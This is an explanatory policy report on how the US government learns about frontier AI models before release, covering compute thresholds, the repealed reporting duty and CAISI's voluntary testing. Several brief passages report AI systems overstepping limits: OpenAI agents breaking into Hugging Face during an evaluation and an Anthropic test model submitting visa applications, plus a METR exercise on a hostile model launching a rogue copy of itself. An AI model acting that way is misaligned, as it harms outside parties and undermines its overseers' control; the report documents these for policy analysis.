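# What the US Government Can Learn About Frontier AI Models in Training Since the Repeal of Executive Order 14110

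## What can be known about an AI model before its release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In the United States a few companies build them, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and each model exists inside the company for weeks or months before the public can use it. During that time the company knows how large the model is and where its files are stored, and it learns more about what the model can do as work continues. The federal government gets most of what it knows about the model from the company.

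Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, let the Commerce Department require developers to report some of this information for the largest training runs. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records, and the duty to report lapsed. The government now learns about models in other ways, including voluntary tests, purchasing contracts, state laws and the British government's testers. These sources vary widely in what they reveal and when.

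### Basic terms

A training run is the computation that produces a model. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on a computer. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. The number that comes up most often in US policy is 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, would take a little under twelve days to perform that many, and a cluster of 10,000 would take almost four months.

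A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. It appeals to lawmakers because a company can estimate the size of a training run before starting it, when there is no model to test. A reporting duty is a legal obligation, not a voluntary agreement, to give the government specified information. Pre-deployment testing is testing by outsiders after a model is trained and before it is released. Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before release or without any release.

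### One model, from chip order to release

A company planning a new flagship model decides how large the training run will be, then buys chips or rents them from a cloud provider. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At this point, the facts are the budget, the number and type of chips, the site and the intended size of the run. Several parties each know some of them. The chip seller has its shipping records, and the cloud provider and the electric utility know roughly how much power the site uses.

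Outsiders can also see some of the computing power available to AI companies. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the largest data centers. It found that sites serving xAI, Anthropic and Meta set records for computing power at a single location in quick succession, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of AI news. But a data center's computing power reveals little about how it is being used, because the same cluster can train one giant model, run thousands of small experiments or answer customers' questions.

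The next stage is pre-training, in which developers feed the model text, images and other data, and the software adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. During this stage the company has a running count of FLOP, a record of the data and a curve called the loss, which tracks how well the unfinished model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Companies seldom publish this curve, but OpenAI released its historical curve in November 2026, and Kaplan released Anthropic's in reply on 4 December.

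Developers usually don't disclose how much computation they use to train a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 14 companies, of which only IBM and Writer disclosed the computation used in their final training run, while nine named their compute provider. Based on Epoch's estimates, the developers whose models probably took the most computation to train disclosed the least about their computation.

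At intervals during the run, engineers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a partly trained model that staff can test, continue training or abandon. Anyone who steals the file can run the model without paying to train it. The company's security staff hold nearly all the information about who can open the files, on which machines, and how the files are protected. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains that creating the weights is hard to undo, because taking a model offline ends misuse by customers but leaves the weights available to steal.

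Post-training makes the raw model useful. In reinforcement learning, the best-known post-training technique, developers reward the model for good outputs and penalize it for bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Much of the evidence of dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or knowledge of pathogens, first appears during post-training, and the company's own staff are the first to see it.

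The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger initial training runs. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a FLOP count. Kaplan states that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that the figure includes post-training. A commenter there replied that the largest Claude models may still exceed it, which seems a fair reading of "most". Either way, a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some models that a government would want to know about.

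A company's staff start using a model well before its release. Anthropic's Mythos was in wide internal use during the later stages of its development, and OpenAI's researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects these cases and lists what a company could report about this stage: the tasks it gives the model, how long the model works without human steering, what share of changes to the training software a human expert reviews, and who has access. The paper counts a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work such as AI research inside the company, even if customers can also buy it. The usual definition is narrower and covers only models that outsiders cannot get.

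A company can develop a model and use it internally without telling any outsider. A public launch produces press coverage and user complaints, but internal use produces "no such signals", according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies may have reason to keep their best future systems in-house for the systems' whole service life. Companies do sometimes invite outsiders in. Wiblin recounts in *Landmark new METR report* that a METR tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic working out how a hostile Claude might launch a rogue copy of itself.

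Next, selected outsiders receive the model, who may include government testers, security firms or favored customers. Pre-deployment testing happens at this stage, and the main federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", organizations with early access. Later that month, OpenAI was apparently limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

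On release day, the company usually publishes a document describing the model's test results and safety measures, and anyone with an account can start testing the model. Officials learn how it behaves at the same time as everyone else. They still may not know how large the training run was, how well the company guards the weights, or whether its staff have already started work on a successor.

### Testing a finished model and seeing a training run

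A test measures one version of a model, with particular tools, on a particular date. METR compares pre-release testing to crash-testing cars or checking toys for choking hazards, where the danger begins when a customer gets the product. It argues that powerful AI is different because three kinds of harm can occur earlier, so a test just before release can come too late to prevent them. Thieves can steal the weights, employees can secretly misuse the model, and the model can pursue unintended goals during training or while in use inside the company.

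Tests can also miss abilities that the model has. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, uses a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how no model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A tester with a smaller budget would have recorded a failure. The company developing the model is less likely to stop early because it has its own chips and months to try.

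Knowledge of a training run and knowledge of a model's capabilities serve different purposes, and the government cannot work out one from the other. An official who knew only that a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP had begun in Texas would know that a large model was coming and where to ask about security, but not whether the model could write a working cyberattack. At that point, the company would not know either. METR calls pre-deployment testing probably necessary but objects to treating it as sufficient.

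### Why officials ask and companies hold back

Current federal policy addresses the risk of cyberattack most directly. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is based on a classified measure of a model's hacking ability. Models might also help people make weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A rival state or criminal group that stole a model's weights would gain such abilities at a small fraction of the cost of developing the model.

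The fastest-growing concern in 2026 is AI that speeds up AI research. Charnock and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic's staff of an average fourfold gain in productivity from an early version of Mythos. If a model helps to build its successor, its flaws can pass to the successor, and only insiders can observe the pace of progress. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and a coalition of others told Senate leaders that neither lawmakers nor the public had meaningful insight into unreleased models. A month later the group proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

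Companies have reasons to keep quiet, some of them good. Competitors can learn from news of a pre-training run what is coming and when, and details of safeguards can help an attacker get around them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, on the ground that it could help other developers. Testing is also a burden, since long tests of research ability take many chips and are hard to run reliably. Government files can leak too, and the Congressional Research Service points out that federal systems holding many sensitive model details would themselves be a target.

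Charnock and colleagues think most of this is manageable if companies publish summaries and give regulators the details in confidence. They concede that nothing can remove the risk that a regulator dislikes what it reads. Some companies have begun to publish information voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. These numbers are useful, but Anthropic chose them and can stop publishing them.

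### Five questions for every route

The text of a policy does not always make clear whether disclosure is compulsory. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 encourages access but does not require it, yet Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting system a de facto licensing regime.

If a developer reports on a model during pre-training, the government has time to ask about security or prepare defenses. By the last month before release, the developer may already have been using the model internally for a long time.

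Before a model's release, the government might receive a FLOP count, a summary of the company's own risk assessment, or working access to the model. Few channels provide all three.

The usefulness of a report on an AI model can depend on which agency receives it and whether that agency may share it. The National Security Agency, the Commerce Department and a state emergency office have different skills and secrecy rules, and a report that one of them cannot pass on may be no use to the others or to Congress.

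What happens if the company says nothing? Sometimes there is a fine or a lost contract, and sometimes there is no consequence at all.

### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 29 August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- 11 October 2024: METR comments on a proposed Commerce Department rule on reporting requirements for advanced models and computing clusters.
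- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames the institute CAISI.
- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a law under which developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- June 2026: The administration restricts Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asks OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 for a time, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* recounts.
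- July 2026: OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.
- 4 August 2026: The White House reviews its testing framework with AI companies and keeps the text secret, Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports.
- 24 August 2026: Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports a push in Congress for containment rules after the Hugging Face break-in.
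- 29 September 2026: Trump and the heads of leading AI companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.
- 4 December 2026: Three major frontier AI bills are before Congress, and the White House's AI task force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report.

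## The reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, 2023 to January 2025

For a little under a year, the federal government could require companies to report on their AI training runs. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defense. Commerce sent out one mandatory survey and proposed quarterly reporting, but President Trump revoked the order before the proposal took effect.

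### Who had to report

The duty applied first to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and usable in many contexts, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against misuse.

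A company cannot apply that definition before it has trained the model, so the order required Commerce to set technical conditions and update them regularly. Until Commerce set them, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene or protein sequences, presumably because these specialized models are small.

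Companies, individuals and organizations that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had a separate duty to report its existence, location and computing power. The duty applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, housed in a single data center with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models, in just under twelve days.

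### What they had to report

Developers had to describe any training under way or planned, including how they protected the process against sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held the model's weights and how they protected those weights. They had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and describe any safety measures they took in response.

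The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidance for red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying itself. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

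Section 4.2 required less than officials suggested. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, that the government wanted to know systems were safe before their release and that companies had to meet that bar. But the section set no safety standard, gave Commerce no power to stop a training run or hold back a release, and gave officials no access to the model. Boak reported that companies had agreed on categories of tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard.

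The duty required a company to disclose a training run at the planning stage, when officials could still ask how it would protect the model's weights.

### The survey of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, issued its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. BIS sent it to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. A later BIS notice in the Federal Register (2024) describes the survey as mandatory and as collecting information responsive to section 4.2(a), which suggests that the questions followed the order's list. BIS called the survey a pilot in a press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

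BIS did not name the companies, say how many there were, or quote their answers in either document. Commerce does not appear to have published any results since, even in summary. This is partly because section 705 of the DPA prohibits disclosing business information from these surveys unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense.

In its September 2024 notice, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. This is the closest thing to a public finding from the survey, though BIS did not attribute the estimate to it. Citing public data from Epoch AI, BIS added that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. The survey was therefore probably most informative about plans, security and computing clusters. Nothing public shows whether officials acted on the answers,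 so it is hard to judge how much the government lost when the duty ended.

### The proposed quarterly reports

BIS announced its proposed rule on 9 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. The rule would have replaced a one-time survey with regular reporting. It would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centers would have counted as companies.

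On 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, anyone conducting or planning a training run above 10^26 operations, or acquiring a cluster above the reporting threshold for clusters, would have emailed BIS about activities planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. It would have had 14 days to fix an incomplete answer. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company would have had seven days to respond but could have asked for more time.

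A company that reported once would have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report, and could stop only after seven such confirmations in a row. Companies that had completed the January survey had to report only changes to their answers.

The questions would have covered the order's three subjects and a fourth, described as other information about safety and reliability or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS listed the fourth among the subjects the order mandated, but section 4.2(a) does not include it. It would have let officials ask about nearly anything, including internal use, which the order did not mention.

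BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, the industry's convention. Chipmakers often advertise speeds that assume the chip can skip multiplications by zero, and BIS excluded those speeds from its measure of clusters. It raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines sit in one data center. It defined training to include post-training as well as pre-training, and left biological models to a separate survey.

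The Federal Register notice put the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all respondents. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's work. BIS acknowledged that the information would be "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

The rule seems never to have moved past the proposal stage. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, listed it as not finalized when the entry was copied in November 2024. There is no sign of a later final rule or of a notice formally withdrawing the proposal. Because a proposed rule binds nobody, no company ever had to file a quarterly report, whether or not the proposal was withdrawn.

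### The repeal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 orders and memoranda in total (Federal Register, 2025). The opening section of Order 14148 criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation but does not mention AI, so it gives no reason for ending the reporting duty.

Executive Order 14148 also assigned the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything the government had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. Three days later the president signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Section 5 (Federal Register, 2025) required the president's science and technology assistant, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national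 security adviser to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under the old AI order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any action the reviewers found to be an obstacle to the new policy, or propose doing so. If that took time, they were to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

The proposed quarterly reports clearly fell within that review. The reviewers had to begin immediately, but the order set no deadline and did not require them to publish their findings. Neither order mentions the survey answers Commerce already held, which the department presumably kept under the same confidentiality rules.

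Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), did not change the powers that statutes give to agencies. BIS lost its instruction to survey AI developers, but the DPA's power to collect information remained. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 had also called for rules requiring US cloud providers to report when foreign customers trained large models. That part relied on emergency powers over malicious cyber activity. In a March 2025 notice to Congress, President Trump stated that the emergency behind those powers, declared in 2015, was still in effect.

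### The arguments over repeal

The administration argued in Executive Order 14179 that existing policies were "barriers to American AI innovation" and that removing them would help the country keep its lead. The order sets "global AI dominance" as the goal and does not name China, but China is the obvious rival. Chinese developers did not have to report to the Commerce Department, so any delay or cost fell only on American companies, whose reports could also have leaked.

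Another objection was to computing thresholds, which Hodan Omaar (2024) criticized in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The 2026 figures below support this criticism.

Eight weeks of staff time looks like a small burden for a leading developer. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A better argument is that the burden could have grown, because the questions were open-ended, some deadlines were a week long, and BIS expected more companies to cross the thresholds as the industry expanded.

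BIS also defended the duty on grounds of competition, arguing in its notice that the defense industry would need advanced models to stay competitive, so the government had to know which models existed, how reliable they were and how well their makers protected them. It also wanted warning of dangerous abilities that an adversary might exploit. Section 4.2 was the only federal duty requiring every covered company to describe how it protected its weights against theft.

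Supporters of the duty have a weaker case on results, since a year of confidential reporting left no public evidence that it improved security. But Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI action plan within 180 days, did not replace it with another reporting duty. A purely voluntary system can work well with cooperative companies, but it is least useful for companies that have something to hide.

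### How quickly a run reaches the threshold

The time a training run takes to cross a compute threshold depends on the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, and utilization, which is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. Utilization is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and assume 35% utilization. Together they perform

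100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

or about 3 × 10^24 per day. Dividing each total by that rate gives the time.

| Training computation | Time on this cluster |
|---|---|
| 10^23 (the order's threshold for biological models) | 48 minutes |
| 10^25 | 3.3 days |
| 3 × 10^25 | 9.9 days |
| 10^26 (the order's general threshold) | 33 days |
| 3 × 10^26 | 99 days |

The biological threshold is very low for a cluster this size, but 100 chips would need 33 days to reach it. A university laboratory or a small company could manage that, so it mattered that BIS counted academic institutions as companies.

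The calculation also shows a gap in the proposed quarterly schedule. Suppose a company decides on 20 April to start a run on 1 June. It has already submitted its April notice, and the run passes 10^26 operations on 4 July. Its next notice is due on 15 July, and its answers to follow-up questions are due in mid-August at the earliest. BIS would learn of the run only after it had ended. Companies usually plan flagship runs much further ahead, so the six-month look-ahead would normally have caught them, but it could have missed a fast follow-up run.

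Modern chips can run faster when they calculate with shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The order and the proposed rule both counted integer and floating-point operations without specifying a precision, so a cluster could reach the reporting threshold with 50,000 H100s or need 100,000, depending on how its owner counted. The ambiguity is growing with newer chips. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir_Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast at 8-bit work as at 16-bit work.

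### What the duty would have caught in 2026

In 2024, almost no existing model had reached the 10^26 threshold. By late 2026, important models fell below it because developers had learned to train capable models with less compute. According to Kaplan, most of that year's Claude models were below it, many by a wide margin. Even if the order had still been in force with its original thresholds, Anthropic could have trained those models without triggering a report.

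The largest models might still have triggered a report. Vladimir_Nesov, an outsider, reads the disclosure as consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having exceeded 10^26 operations. He puts Opus 4.5 through 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, below that. He also considers a case in which Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods developed since then make computation about three times as effective. A company could then build an equally strong model now with about 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold, and the next round of improvements would put such a model below it.

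The answer is less certain for other companies, because most of them keep their training totals secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes his company trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his remarks. If he is right, the old duty would have covered more of its competitors' models than Anthropic's own. A compute threshold is more likely to cover models that were trained inefficiently, and it can miss a very capable model from an efficient developer.

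The wording of the proposed rule could have opened another gap. The order covered any *model* trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the proposed rule covered any training *run* above that number. Developers now often continue training an existing model. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations in one run and another 6 × 10^25 in a second would clearly have passed the order's threshold, but its developer could have argued that neither run passed the threshold in the proposed rule.

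Two features of the duty might have made up for some of this. The first is the cluster threshold, which did not depend on how efficient training was. The major developers use clusters far above 10^20 operations per second, so Commerce would have learned the location and computing power of those clusters, either from the developer or from the cloud company that owned the machines, but not which models were being trained on them.

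Follow-up questions were a second way BIS might have learned about models below the threshold. Once a company had reported a single large run or cluster, BIS could ask about its work on dual-use foundation models, and the fourth, catch-all subject could have covered models below the threshold. BIS wrote that it intended the requirements to apply to models that met the technical conditions, so a company might have refused to answer questions about other models. But officials could at least have asked, and for a company as large as Anthropic or OpenAI this could have mattered more than the threshold.

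A company had to report a model above the threshold whether it meant to sell it or keep it in-house. Kaplan's chart includes three models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had not released (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. Had section 4.2 still been in force in 2026, Commerce might have known about these models months before the public did, provided that their training runs were large enough.

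Commerce could have changed the thresholds, since the order required regular updates. In 2024, BIS predicted that more companies would cross them as the technology advanced, and it suggested that future updates might limit how many of those companies the rule covered. If Commerce had raised the thresholds to keep pace with bigger training runs, the rule would have covered even fewer of the 2026 models.

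Anthropic now argues for a lower threshold. When it backed California's SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure, it called that number a starting point, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish said publicly that the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors and that this was reasonable. A run on the example cluster would cross 10^25 in a little over three days, so the lower threshold would cover many routine experiments as well as flagship models. Limiting it to large developers would exempt small companies and universities.

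McCandlish also wants regulators to look beyond the size of a single run, to what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have been discussing pre-training loss as a basis for voluntary limits. That measure would not solve the problem alone because, as Kaplan points out, it does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows. A new reporting duty could combine several triggers, but only the count of operations is available before a run starts.

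## The renamed federal testing center and its voluntary agreements

President Trump's first-day order ended the mandatory survey of AI developers but left in place a small NIST office, now called CAISI, that tests their models. Five companies have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and any of them can stop. The agreements give CAISI access to working models, which the old reporting requirement never did, but little of the information that requirement covered.

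### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The office began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department created in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Its staff drafted guidance to help developers measure and reduce the risks of their models. In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

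Three months later it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, because much of the expertise needed to judge whether a model's answers are dangerous was in other agencies. A software engineer at NIST can check whether a model broke into a test computer, but a biologist has to judge whether its advice on growing a pathogen would work, and the nuclear weapons experts are at the Energy Department's laboratories. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members were the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department, with ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

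On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would be industry's main contact in the government for testing, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of abilities that might threaten national security. It would also look for hidden flaws in foreign AI systems, track the competition between countries, and represent the United States abroad in opposing regulation that Commerce considered burdensome.

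Under its new mission, CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The earlier joint test of OpenAI's o1 model by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also covered software and AI development, measuring how well the model could do the work of building other AI systems. The 2025 list omits this ability but does not forbid testing for it.

The center's practices changed less than its language. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the expectation that the center would turn from safety to acceleration, but reports that it kept testing models. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI. Most documents about the center use the name CAISI.

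### What the AI Action Plan asked for

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, consists mostly of recommended actions for federal agencies. Curl sorted them by agency and counted roughly 125 to 150, depending on how one treats actions shared between agencies. Most concern power plants, chips, exports or the government's own use of AI. The table lists those that could help officials learn about frontier models, American or foreign.

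| Recommended action | Who would do it | What officials could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers | CAISI, with agencies that know about weapons and cyberattacks | What a US model can do, if its developer hands it over |
| Build and update national security tests for AI | CAISI, security agencies, research institutions | How to measure dangerous abilities |
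| Help leading US developers protect their AI from hackers and disloyal staff | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI, intelligence agencies | How well a company guards its models, if it lets them look |
| Add AI to the government's procedures for responding to cyber incidents, and encourage the sharing of AI vulnerabilities | CAISI, Homeland Security, Defense, intelligence agencies | Flaws and attacks, once someone has found them |
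| Set up a center for sharing information on AI security threats | Homeland Security, with CAISI | Threats to power, water and other critical systems |
| Examine adversaries' AI systems for security flaws and foreign influence | CAISI | How Chinese models compare with US ones, and where they are unsafe |
| Test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | CAISI | Political slant in Chinese models |
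| Collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Intelligence agencies, Energy, CAISI, White House staff | What other countries are building |

Only the testing partnership would give government staff access to an unreleased American model. The plan's rationale is that US companies lead the field, so their models' dangerous abilities are a preview of what adversaries will have later. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed this part of the plan on behalf of the Institute for Law & AI and added that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what the agencies did.

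The plan did not restore the reporting duty or propose a substitute. It has intelligence agencies gather information about foreign frontier projects, but it assigns no one to ask American companies how large their training runs are, when they start or what happens to a model before release. Helping companies with security could have given officials some of this information, since they cannot help protect a model's weights without learning how the company protects them now. This would also require the company's consent.

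In October 2026 the administration moved slightly towards compulsion, but only for security incidents. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. In response, the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, required all AI companies to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as the task force's first "action". The task force called it a national security obligation, but its statement named no penalty, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Officials would learn nothing from this requirement about a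 training run that produces no incident.

### Ten million dollars and three directors

CAISI is small for its job. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with benefits, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Anthropic spent as much on computing and infrastructure every two and a quarter hours in the third quarter of 2026.

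A larger budget would let CAISI test more of what companies offer, but it would not by itself give CAISI more access, because the companies decide what to hand over. A single hacking exercise can use a billion tokens if a model makes ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens each, and the testers have several areas to cover in a few weeks. The number of skilled testers is probably the tighter limit, because they have to write new exercises as soon as models master the old ones.

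The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, who held the job for four days. The trade publication MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic. His replacement was Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science who had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit. Fall resigned in July after three months.

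The Commerce Department told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would run the center until a successor arrived (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). The department expected to announce the successor within weeks, but the center still had no permanent head in November.

Burns's removal is in tension with the Action Plan, which asked agencies, including CAISI, to recruit leading AI researchers. Many of those researchers work or have worked for a leading AI company. A former Anthropic employee who oversees tests of Anthropic's and its rivals' models has a conflict of interest, but agencies have ordinary ways to handle that, such as keeping the person out of decisions about a former employer. A rule against hiring from the companies would leave CAISI far fewer candidates, and CAISI already pays much less than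 the companies do.

### The terms of the agreements

The 2024 agreements gave the institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. Commerce later renegotiated both to fit Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government had announced no such agreement with Google or xAI in the previous twenty months. A Commerce spokesperson told Axios that the older partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". A memorandum of understanding (MOU) records what two parties intend to do and usually binds neither. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

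NIST's short announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest public description of the terms. CAISI may test models before the public can use them, assess them again afterwards and do related research. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce. The agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides whether to fix any flaw CAISI points out.

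Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A commercial model will usually refuse to help write an attack on a bank's network, and a tester who sees only refusals cannot tell whether the model is capable of helping. That matters because safeguards sometimes fail, and anyone who stole the model's weights could remove the safeguards. Tests without safeguards measure what a model could do in the worst case but are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can get from it, so CAISI needs both versions.

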